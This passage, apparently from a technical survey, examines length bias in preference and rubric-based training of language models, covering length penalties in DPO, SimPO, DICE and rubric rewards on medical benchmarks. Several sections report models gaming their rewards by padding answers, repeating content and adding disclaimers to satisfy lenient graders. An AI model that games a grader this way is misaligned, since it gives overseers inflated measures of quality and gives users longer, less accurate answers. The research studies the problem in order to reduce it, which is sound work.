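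Every value of $\alpha$ produces a different dataset $\mathcal{D}(\alpha)$ from the same answers. Chen and colleagues look for the value that brings the average length gap closest to zero:

$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_\alpha\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}(\alpha)}\big[\,|y_w|-|y_l|\,\big]\Big|.$$

Testing a value of $\alpha$ takes far less compute than training a model because it only requires rescoring the existing answers and picking new pairs. The length gap changes in jumps as answers overtake each other in the ranking, so ordinary gradient methods don't work, but a standard search over one number works well. In the first round, the search gave $\alpha = 0.023$, and the average gap fell from 1,031 characters to −21. For the baseline prompted judge, the search gave a penalty of zero.

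A penalty that closes the gap may overcorrect for the judge's bias. In the four-answer example, where length had no systematic relationship with quality, a penalty of 0.3 points per 1,000 characters would cancel the bias exactly and make B the chosen answer. But suppose longer answers were better by an average of 0.2 points per 1,000 characters. Scores would then rise by 0.5 points per 1,000 characters, and under the normal approximation used earlier, the gap would close only when the penalty reached 0.5. The search would therefore remove the 0.2 points of real quality along with the 0.3 points of bias. The length-controlled win rate has the same weakness.

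Chen and colleagues defend their target by pointing to UltraFeedback, the public preference dataset used in the first round of DPO. Its chosen and rejected answers have almost the same average length, so a good dataset needn't favour long answers, although the right length gap could be different for another model's answers.

### The right penalty and twice as much

Chen and colleagues tested three penalties in one round of training on Zephyr 7B, an open model that started with an LC win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%. They ran the test once with only newly generated pairs and once with half the pairs drawn from UltraFeedback. They call this mixing "experience replay" and use it to stop the model from forgetting what it learned in its first round of DPO.

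| Training pairs | Penalty | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new | None | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| All new | $\alpha^*$ (0.023) | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| All new | $2\alpha^*$ (0.046) | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
| Half from UltraFeedback | None | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half from UltraFeedback | $\alpha^*$ (0.023) | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
| Half from UltraFeedback | $2\alpha^*$ (0.046) | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

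With only new pairs and no penalty, the raw win rate rose by 4.7 points but the LC rate rose by just 0.6, so most of the apparent progress was associated with length. Compared with no penalty, the penalty $\alpha^*$ raised the LC rate by 5.6 points. It also raised the raw rate by 3.9 points, even though answers were 461 characters shorter. An evaluation judge biased toward long answers would normally have scored the shorter ones lower, so their content had very likely improved. This is probably because length had determined which answer was preferred in many pairs, and the penalty let other differences determine it.

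Doubling the penalty undid most of this. With only new pairs, answers shrank to 876 characters, the raw rate fell below its starting value, and the LC rate was 4.5 points lower than with $\alpha^*$. Since the LC rate is meant to adjust for short answers, this drop suggests the model had started omitting useful content. A large enough penalty makes brevity the main difference between chosen and rejected answers, and DPO then amplifies that difference.

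The ablation tests only three values, so the best penalty could lie somewhat above or below $\alpha^*$. Still, the search found a good value without using the benchmark. Guessing would have been risky, since a penalty off by a factor of two lost most of the benefit. There is no comparable way to set $\rho$ from the data, though a developer could similarly raise $\rho$ until the average gap closes.

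Two full rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's LC win rate to 20.7% and that of a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B from 18.2% to 27.6%. On Arena-Hard, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge, the Llama model improved from 22.3% to 39.1%. Chen and colleagues chose the amount of replay and the value of $\beta$ by their results on AlpacaEval 2, which probably inflates those results a little. They also found that the same amount of replay did best on both benchmarks.

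The Llama results suggest that balanced pairs don't entirely stop the growth in length. The raw win rate went from 2.7 points below the LC win rate before training to 0.7 above it after one round and 3.4 above it after two, which usually means that answers got longer. Even when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, the chosen ones can be longer for some kinds of prompt and shorter for others. The model could learn both tendencies and still write longer answers on a benchmark with a different mix of prompts.

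Even with length control, the LC win rate fell in a third round to 14.0% for Zephyr and 20.6% for Llama, which erased most of the gains. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the drop.

### Measuring length against the other answers

A fixed penalty per character treats an extra 500 characters the same way in a one-line reply and in an essay. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), from the same three institutions as the meta-rewarding paper, adjusts for this by comparing each answer with the others to the same prompt. For the answer with score $s$ and length $l$, the new score is

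$$\frac{s-\bar{s}}{\sigma_s}-\rho\,\frac{l-\bar{l}}{\sigma_l},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{l}$ are the averages for that prompt and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_l$ the standard deviations. Here $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty, not the width of a band, and the researchers usually set it between 0 and 0.5. In the four-answer example, D keeps the highest score until $\rho$ reaches 0.25, after which B overtakes it. At 0.3 the pair is therefore B and A, the same as with the band rule. But this penalty applies to every answer, including those with clearly different scores, so an answer that is much longer than the others needs a much higher score to stay on top.

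The paper used this control to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to write out private thoughts before answering. A comparison model was trained in the same way but without the thoughts, and its LC win rate rose from 24.9% to 48.4% in four rounds. That is well above the meta-rewarding result, but the labels came from ArmoRM, an external reward model, so the figure doesn't show what self-judging can achieve.

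Length control can also apply when there are no preference pairs. In *SERL* (2025), a model compares its own answers two at a time, and reinforcement learning trains it directly on a reward based on how often each answer wins. Each win is weighted by the ratio of the loser's length to the winner's, so a win by a shorter answer counts for more. If each win simply counts for this ratio, D's three wins in the four-answer example count for 0.43, 0.57 and 0.71, or 1.71 in total. B wins only twice, against A and C, but those wins count for 0.75 and 1.25, and its total of 2.00 is the highest reward. However, the ratio ignores why the loser was short. If a complete answer of 2,000 characters beats a 500-character answer that left out half the question, the win counts for only 0.25.

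## Penalizing length in the training loss

A developer can also leave the preference pairs as they are and change the loss. Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount of reward for every token, while other methods divide an answer's log-probability by its length.

### Deriving the penalized loss

Park and colleagues add a cost of $\alpha$ per token to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

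Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures drift from the reference model. The reward $r$ is still the one behind the preference labels, including any length bias. The rest follows the derivation of DPO. The best model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x).$$

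Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the two rewards matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels again. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big[\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big].$$

The first two terms form the preference margin, and ordinary DPO uses only these. The length term has a plus sign because solving for $r$ moved the penalty to the other side of the equation. When the chosen answer is longer, its extra length accounts for part of the judge's preference, leaving less for the model to learn.

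This sign is easy to get wrong. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derive the loss from an objective that subtracts the penalty, but they print the loss with a minus sign. That loss would match an objective that adds $\alpha$ to the reward for every extra token, so it would encourage longer answers.

A pair's influence on the model is proportional to $1-\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the quantity in square brackets. The table gives $1-\sigma(u)$ for $\alpha=0.02$ and a preference margin of zero, which is the margin at the start of training.

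| Chosen answer, compared with the rejected one | $u$ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | 2 | 0.12 |
| Equally long | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens shorter | −2 | 0.88 |

Ordinary DPO would give all three pairs a weight of 0.5. With the penalty, a pair whose chosen answer is shorter counts about seven times as much as one whose chosen answer is longer. If the chosen answer is 250 tokens longer, or roughly 1,000 characters, the weight falls to 0.007 and the pair has almost no effect at first.

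The penalty also changes the preference margin that training converges to. If a judge prefers one answer to another with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest when the margin equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ minus $\alpha$ times the difference in length. Suppose the judge picks an answer 88% of the time and that answer is 100 tokens longer. The log-odds are about 2, and a penalty of 0.02 per token cancels them, so the model learns no preference between the two answers. This is the right outcome if the judge's length bias adds 0.02 per token to the log-odds, but if the longer answer was actually better, the model fails to learn a real preference.

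### Shorter answers at little cost in quality

Park and colleagues tested the loss on the two human preference datasets on which ordinary DPO had doubled answer length. With $\alpha$ set to 0.01 for conversations and 0.05 for summaries, the models' answers grew only slightly longer. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the answers human raters had preferred. At the same $\beta$, the penalty slightly raised the win rate for conversations and slightly lowered it for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a clear drop in win rate would have been unsurprising.

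The benefit of the penalty is easier to see when comparing models that write answers of similar length. Raising $\beta$ also shortens answers, but it limits every other change to the model too. Penalized models with a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalized models with $\beta=0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20% higher for conversations and 15% higher for summaries. The penalized models had also drifted further from the reference model, so they had changed in ways other than length.

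In the conversation run where ordinary DPO's win rate had peaked early, the penalized model kept improving through two passes over the data. Compared with ordinary DPO, it finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the drift. This supports the idea that DPO's early focus on length interferes with learning subtler features.

The penalty made little difference in a smaller experiment with Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, the model scored 6.50 on MT-Bench with the penalty, with answers averaging 269 tokens, and 6.48 without it, with answers averaging 276 tokens. UltraFeedback's pairs have almost no length gap, and ordinary DPO had added only 24 tokens, so there was little for the penalty to correct.

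The right $\alpha$ is hard to predict from the data. In the simplified model used earlier, where training changes only the probability of stopping, a penalty of about 0.0007 per token would prevent any growth on the conversation data, and a penalty of 0.01 would shrink the average answer from 78 tokens to about 10. In actual training, answers still grew slightly at 0.01, partly because training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. Park and colleagues found that a strong penalty made DPO's implicit reward fall with length on the training answers, but it still rose with length on answers the model wrote itself. A penalty that is strong enough for the training pairs may therefore be too weak for the model's own answers.

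### Three rounds with and without the penalty

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the penalty in repeated rounds of training. They started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round used pairs from Nectar, a public dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. This round had no length penalty because OpenChat's answers averaged 1,376 characters, compared with around 2,000 for leading models.

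In the second and third rounds, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt, and Starling-RM-34B, the external reward model, picked the better one. The loss now included a penalty of 0.02 per token, and the latest model also served as the reference model. A comparison run followed the same steps without the penalty. Liu and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for the comparison run and reused the values in the penalized run, so the tuning should not have favoured the penalized run.

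| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Plain DPO on the Nectar pairs | 29.6% | 30.4% | – | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Round 1, before the penalty | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 | – | – |
| Round 2, penalized | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 | – | – |
| Round 3, penalized | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 20.7% | 7.02 |
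| Round 3, unpenalized | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | 18.1% | 6.41 |

Without the penalty, answers almost tripled in length between the first and third rounds, and the raw win rate ended 12 points above the length-controlled (LC) rate. The paper's discussion gives the LC rate as 12%, but its results table has 45.5%, so the 12 must be the gap between the two rates.

The penalty raised the final LC rate by 5 points and lowered the raw rate by 7.3. The true difference in quality may be larger than 5 points, because the LC correction is less reliable for a model that nearly always writes much more than the reference. Even without the penalty, the model gained 16 LC points after the first round, compared with 21 for the penalized model. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from repeated training on fresh answers, which both runs had.

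In sample answers, the extra length consisted of repetition. Asked why the Moon is visible during the day, the unpenalized model gave a numbered list and a summary, then a step-by-step breakdown of the same points, then another summary. Its answer about teaching a cat French repeated the advice in several lists until it hit the token limit.

Starling's own tendency to score longer answers higher probably contributed. Liu and colleagues had the final penalized model write several answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and used Starling to select one. The selected answers averaged 2,259 characters with 8 candidates and 2,340 with 64, compared with 2,045 without selection. The LC rate also rose, to 61.6% with 64 candidates, so Starling was selecting for quality as well. Under the normal approximation used earlier, these lengths imply that, of two answers to the same prompt, the one Starling selects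 is about 150 characters longer on average. If the gap in the training pairs was similar, DPO again lengthened answers far beyond its data.

In the penalized run, Starling's average score for the model's answers rose from −5.28 in round 2 to −4.31 in round 3. The model that wrote the round 3 answers gave slightly shorter answers on AlpacaEval than its predecessor, so the higher score probably didn't come from longer answers.

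### Arena-Hard and arithmetic

The results on Arena-Hard are much less favourable. Plain DPO on the Nectar pairs scored 22.1%, higher than either model after three rounds. The margin of error on this benchmark is typically about two points, so the penalized model's 20.7% may not be a real decline. But the two extra rounds, which added 21 LC points on AlpacaEval, did not improve results on these harder questions.

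Liu and colleagues say their model reaches the level of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, it does about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, which provides the reference answers. On Arena-Hard, it wins only about a fifth of comparisons against an older GPT-4 from March 2023. The claim therefore holds only for everyday requests scored by a GPT-4 judge.

The unpenalized model scored lowest of the three trained models on Arena-Hard, even though its answers were 5,600 characters long and the benchmark's score has no length correction. Repetition and answers cut off by the token limit may have outweighed any benefit of length with the judge.

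Arithmetic also got worse. The GSM8K score rose from 72.0 before training to 73.7 after the first round, then fell to 66.4 after the second and 65.8 after the third. The length penalty began in the second round, and it could plausibly make a model skip steps in its working. But that round also replaced Nectar's answers with the model's own and GPT-4's rankings with Starling's choices, and there is no GSM8K score for the unpenalized run to help separate these explanations. Yuan and colleagues' model also got worse on GSM8K without any length penalty, so the penalty isn't needed to explain such a decline.

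### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big[\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big].$$

It has no reference model. The positive constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, which keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart after the model ranks them correctly.

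The division is needed because a total log-probability favours short answers, as in Fu and colleagues' theory. Suppose each token has a log-probability of −0.5, the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Their totals are −100 and −50, so the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and training pushes it strongly towards the long answer. If the chosen answer were the short one, the ranking would already be right and the pair would have almost no effect. The model would then learn mainly from pairs with longer chosen answers, the opposite of what happens with Park and colleagues' penalty. After the division, both answers score −0.5, so both kinds of pair count equally.

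In Fu and colleagues' loop, the total decides which answer receives the reward. Here the labels are fixed, and the model has to raise the total of whichever answer the judge chose.

Meng and colleagues tested the parts of their loss on two versions of Mistral 7B. For the first, they fine-tuned the base model themselves before preference training, and for the second they used Mistral's own instruction-tuned model.

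| | Base: LC / raw win rate | Instruct: LC / raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% / 12.5% | 26.8% / 24.9% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 17.4% / 12.8% | 27.3% / 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% / 20.8% | 32.1% / 34.8% |
| SimPO with no target margin | 16.8% / 14.3% | 30.9% / 34.2% |
| SimPO with no division by length | 11.9% / 13.2% | 19.1% / 19.7% |

Removing the division by length from SimPO did the most damage and led the model to write long, repetitive text. It also raised the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability, which on held-out answers was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. This correlation is a poor guide to how much a model writes, though, because DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

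Because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds the target margin, the table doesn't show that dividing by length works better than subtracting a penalty. Without the margin, SimPO scored slightly below penalized DPO on the base model but stayed ahead on the instruction-tuned one. The penalty changed DPO's LC rate only modestly, by +2.3 and +0.5 points on Mistral and by −0.6 and +0.8 points on two versions of Llama 3 8B.

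Dividing by length doesn't guarantee stable answer lengths either. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, average length fell from 1,899 characters to 1,825 with SimPO and 1,837 with DPO. On Gemma 2 9B, trained with labels from a stronger reward model, SimPO raised it from 1,571 to 1,833. Gemma's length-controlled (LC) win rate also rose, from 51.1% to 72.4%, so the extra length is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

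SimPO gives the model less incentive to write longer answers than DPO does, but some incentive remains. Suppose a model halves its probability of stopping at each token from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles its average answer from 100 tokens to 200. For a pair with a chosen answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, that change alone adds 0.05 to the quantity inside DPO's logistic function when $\beta=0.1$. With SimPO at $\beta=2$, a typical setting, it adds 0.007.

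Subtracting a penalty can go further than dividing by length and favour shorter answers, because it gives extra weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. The developer can raise $\alpha$ if the judge is strongly biased, but has to find a suitable value. Dividing by length avoids that choice but can't be adjusted to match the judge's bias.

### Length normalization added to DPO

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, apply the division to DPO as part of a method with a different aim. DPO can make the chosen and rejected answers less likely at the same time, which shifts probability to answers outside the training data. To prevent this, they add a term that keeps the pair's combined probability near its starting value:

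$$\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term, and $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without this averaging, the shorter answer would usually dominate the sum.

Adding the term to length-normalized DPO raised the LC win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points on three models. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, and its scores for the full method differ by 2 to 4 points between two sets of results, so it doesn't clearly compare ordinary DPO with DPO plus length normalization alone. SimPO's advantage over DPO depended on the model. SimPO's LC win rate was 2.7 points higher than DPO's on Mistral 7B and 5.0 points higher on Llama 3.1 8B, but 3.8 points lower on OLMo 7B (5.2%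 against 9.0%).

### Labels from outside the model

| Loss | Source of labels | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a length penalty | Human raters, or GPT-4 for UltraFeedback | One |
| The same penalty in repeated rounds | GPT-4 in round 1, then Starling-RM-34B | Three |
| SimPO | GPT-4 for UltraFeedback, or a separate reward model | One |
| Length-normalized DPO with the added term | GPT-4 for UltraFeedback | One |

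None of the four papers that introduced these methods tests its loss in a training loop where the model judges its own responses. The evidence on length control with self-generated labels comes from methods that change the scores or how pairs are chosen, such as the band rule in meta-rewarding training and Chen and colleagues' penalty.

The penalized loss would work the same way with a model's own labels, since it needs only a chosen answer, a rejected answer and their lengths. Setting $\alpha$ would be the difficult part. A constant value kept length steady for two rounds with Starling, whose bias was fixed. A self-judge changes after every update, and if its preference for length grew, the same $\alpha$ would become too weak. Liu and colleagues' run is therefore good evidence that a penalty can control growth over repeated rounds, but weaker evidence that one value of $\alpha$ would be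 enough in self-rewarding training. Im and colleagues say that their added term does not generalize to online settings, where a model trains on newly generated answers.

If the self-judge scored answers by SimPO's average log-probability, padding could improve an answer's score. For example, a 100-token answer might average −0.5 per token. Adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition that average −0.05 would raise its overall average to −0.275.

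### When length is a poor measure of verbosity

Like the LC win rate, a length penalty treats repetition and useful detail the same. A chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer because it warns about a dangerous drug interaction gets the same initial weight of 0.12 as one that is 100 tokens longer because it repeats itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity don't always go together, and suggest replacing length with a verbosity score from a separately trained model.

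Their answers about the Moon illustrate the problem. The penalized answer is far easier to read, but it wrongly says that the Moon is easiest to see by day when it is nearly in line with the Sun and the Earth. The unpenalized answer also has errors, including a claim that a full moon looks brighter than the Sun. But its most useful sentence correctly says that the Moon is easy to see in daytime around its first and last quarters. That sentence comes after the answer's first summary, so cutting the answer off there would have removed it.

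A short answer can also hide a mistake. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul rental truck. The ordinary DPO model's answer rambles about plastic packaging and the number of trips needed to move two couches. The penalized model's answer is short and direct, but it includes an apparently invented requirement that renters have at least 2.5 years of driving experience. GPT-4 still preferred this answer to the one human raters had chosen.

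## Length growth when models are rewarded for meeting rubrics

In some newer forms of self-rewarding training, a judge checks each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes answers that meet more of the criteria more likely. These methods don't use preference pairs. Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt was also a rubric, but it applied the same criteria to every request, while the newer rubrics are specific to each request. For a question about headaches, one criterion might be that the answer names the symptoms that need urgent care.

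Answers have grown longer under rubric rewards, even though splitting one broad judgment into many narrow ones should leave less room for a judge's general preference for long answers. Part of the growth has a cause that doesn't depend on judge bias.

### From a checklist to a reward

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, calculate the reward for an answer as

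$$S=\frac{\sum_k p_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0} p_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults carry negative points. A final step limits $S$ to between 0 and 1.

GRPO then turns the rewards in a group into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in score matter as much as a large one. If four answers meet 6, 6, 6 and 7 of ten equal criteria, the last gets the same advantage as if it had met all ten. Training therefore favours longer answers even if they only occasionally meet one extra criterion.

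### Why covering more ground pays

The model normally writes its answer without seeing the rubric, so it has to guess the criteria. Suppose each distinct point in an answer has a 10% chance of satisfying any given criterion of the form "mentions X", independently of the other points. An answer with $n$ points then meets, on average, a fraction $1-0.9^n$ of these criteria. That is 41% with 5 points and 88% with 20, even if the judge makes no mistakes and does not favor longer answers.

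Criteria about what an answer must not contain favor shorter answers. If each point independently has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with $n$ points has no false statements with probability $0.97^n$. The table combines the two kinds of criteria in different proportions.

| Points in the answer | "Mentions X" criteria met | No false statements | Reward with 90% of weight on mentions | Reward with 50% of weight on mentions |
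|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 86% | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 65% | 74% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 88% | 54% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 99% | 30% | 0.92 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, the reward is highest at 17 points. With 90% of the weight on mentions, it keeps rising until 46.

Real rubrics can be just as lopsided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from a public collection. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. The researchers point out that it is easy to list the facts an answer should include and much harder to list all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

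In their experiments on medical prompts, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct earned about 25% of the available reward, as scored by three stronger models. With the rubric in its instructions, the same model earned 75%. Reinforcement learning with a weak grader never raised its score above 38% when the rubric was not in its instructions. Most of the missed criteria were therefore things the model could write but left out unless told to include them, and covering more topics is one way to meet more of them.

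### A model that grades itself on medical questions

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations with criteria from physicians. Each prompt had an average of 11 criteria, which the grader judged separately. In the main method, the model being trained graded its own answers, so the grader changed with every update. In the baseline, a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-32B graded the answers.

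Responses in both runs grew to the training limit of 6,144 tokens within 700 to 800 steps. The self-grading model reached the limit first, so self-grading may have sped up the growth, but responses also grew without it. Ye and colleagues do not state whether response length includes reasoning. Qwen3-32B can write out its reasoning before answering, and a limit on generated tokens normally covers both, so the final answers may have grown less than the total length did.

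GPT-4.1, an outside judge, graded the finished models on 1,000 harder HealthBench prompts.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| After training with the frozen grader | 0.446 |
| After self-grading, sampling temperature 0.6 for the grader | 0.486 |
| After self-grading, sampling temperature 1.0 for the grader | 0.500 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |

The training runs shared the same data, settings and length limit, so the comparison between graders is fairly clean. The outside judge also matters because Qwen3-32B is lenient, giving the untrained model's answers 0.288, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them.

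Neither the reward nor the test score corrects for length. The test uses the same kind of rubric as training, so it also rewards broad coverage. Some of the gain probably did not come from length, since the self-grading model's score kept rising after its responses had reached the training limit. This is not conclusive, because the test allowed up to 32,768 tokens, so the model could write more there than in training.

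The score breakdown is consistent with both real improvement and excess length. Completeness and attention to context improved significantly, while communication quality got worse as answers became less concise and harder to read.

Ye and colleagues also describe a "virtuous cycle" in which longer responses go along with better grading, which provides better rewards. They measured grading by its agreement with physicians, weighting "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, and found that agreement changed in step with response length. Two quantities that both rise during training will change together whether or not one affects the other. The changes in agreement can also be tiny. In the run with the frozen grader, agreement rose from 0.670 to 0.675, while changing only the sampling temperature moved the original model's score between 0.668 and 0.671.

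Another of their experiments suggests that better grading is not enough. Adding 1,000 gradings by GPT-4.1 to the training data improved grading but lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the harder prompts. The smaller Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.354 to 0.380. The researchers suspect that the larger model already graded well enough and that the second training goal interfered with the first.

### Growth under outside graders

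Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct using other models as graders, so self-judging can't explain the length growth in their experiments. The trained model has no separate reasoning mode, so the lengths refer to the text a user would see. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

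| Grader | Agreement with panel: medical / science | Growth in length: medical | Growth in length: science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 4.1 times | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

With the strong grader, medical answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. If answers in the weak-grader run started at the same length, they reached about 8,500 characters, or roughly 2,100 tokens. The 2,000-token training limit may have been the only thing that stopped them from growing further.

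A weak grader may encourage more growth because it credits vague coverage. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or just touched on its topic. By the end of medical training, the whole panel rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous check, up from 39% at the start. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Better grading thus reduces the growth, but length still increased 2.8-fold with a grader that agrees with the panel on 92% of criteria.

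The incentive to include more content probably explains much of the remaining length growth. Over training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

To relate this to length, Mahmoud and colleagues followed 500 prompts through eight saved versions of the model and compared each answer with the average for its prompt, which removes differences between easy and hard prompts. Length had a correlation of 0.525 with presence criteria met and −0.005 with absence criteria met. The researchers claim only a correlation, and their method does not remove the effect of training time. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither influenced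 the other.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims in total (a correlation of 0.439) and more incorrect ones (0.204), but not a higher proportion of incorrect ones (−0.008). This matches the example above, where each added point carries the same small risk of error.

When the panel of three judges used the rubric, it preferred the strong-grader medical model's answers overall to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges scored the trained model higher than the untrained one on completeness (5.63 versus 4.56), but lower on factual correctness (4.00 versus 4.85) and conciseness (2.80 versus 5.71).

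However, the comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral about length, because the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes judges more likely to rule against the longer answers. No human experts repeated the comparison.

On HealthBench prompts, which were not part of training, the same model's answers grew by a factor of only 1.7. Its overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original medical prompts. HealthBench gives absence criteria more weight (22.5%), but that can't explain the smaller growth because the model never trained on those rubrics. Training with a more balanced rubric would directly test whether the imbalance causes the growth.

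### Penalties that a judge has to notice

A rubric can subtract points for padding. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for rubric grading that supports such penalties. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 10 points in total and the penalty for padding is 3 points. A concise answer that earns 8 points scores 0.8, while a padded version that earns one more point but incurs the penalty scores 0.6.

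This works only if the judge recognizes padding. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash, an outside model, on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations labeled by whether the visible reply was too short, too long or about right. It recognized 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. At that rate, the 3-point penalty lowers a padded answer's score by an average of 0.42 points, and its expected score is 0.86, higher than the concise answer's. The penalty would have to exceed 7 points to outweigh one extra point from padding.

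The 14% figure is imprecise because it comes from part of a small test set, and a judge with clearer instructions might do better. Still, a program can count words without error, so there is little reason to use a judge for that.

### A hard limit on the final answer

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a word count to control the length of research plans. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to write plans for research goals. Another model had extracted these goals, and ten criteria for each, from published papers. A frozen copy of the initial model graded the plans using the criteria and a reference solution that the model being trained didn't have access to.

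In early experiments, the plans became much longer. The researchers give two reasons: a longer plan is likely to address more criteria, and language-model judges tend to favour long text. Their remedy was to let the model reason freely but limit the final plan to 750 words. The reward became

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}}-\mathbf{1}[\text{plan too long or wrongly formatted}].$$

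The last term is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A plan over the limit can therefore earn at most 0, no more than a plan within the limit that meets no criteria. Reasoning outside the marked plan didn't count toward the 750 words, but the whole output was limited to 2,048 tokens. A 750-word plan takes up about 1,000 tokens, leaving roughly half the output for reasoning.

The frozen grader was potentially unreliable. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a grader, it wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria. Goel and colleagues had also found models of this size too lenient, so they made their grader list a plan's weaknesses before checking the criteria. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness and unnecessary cost.

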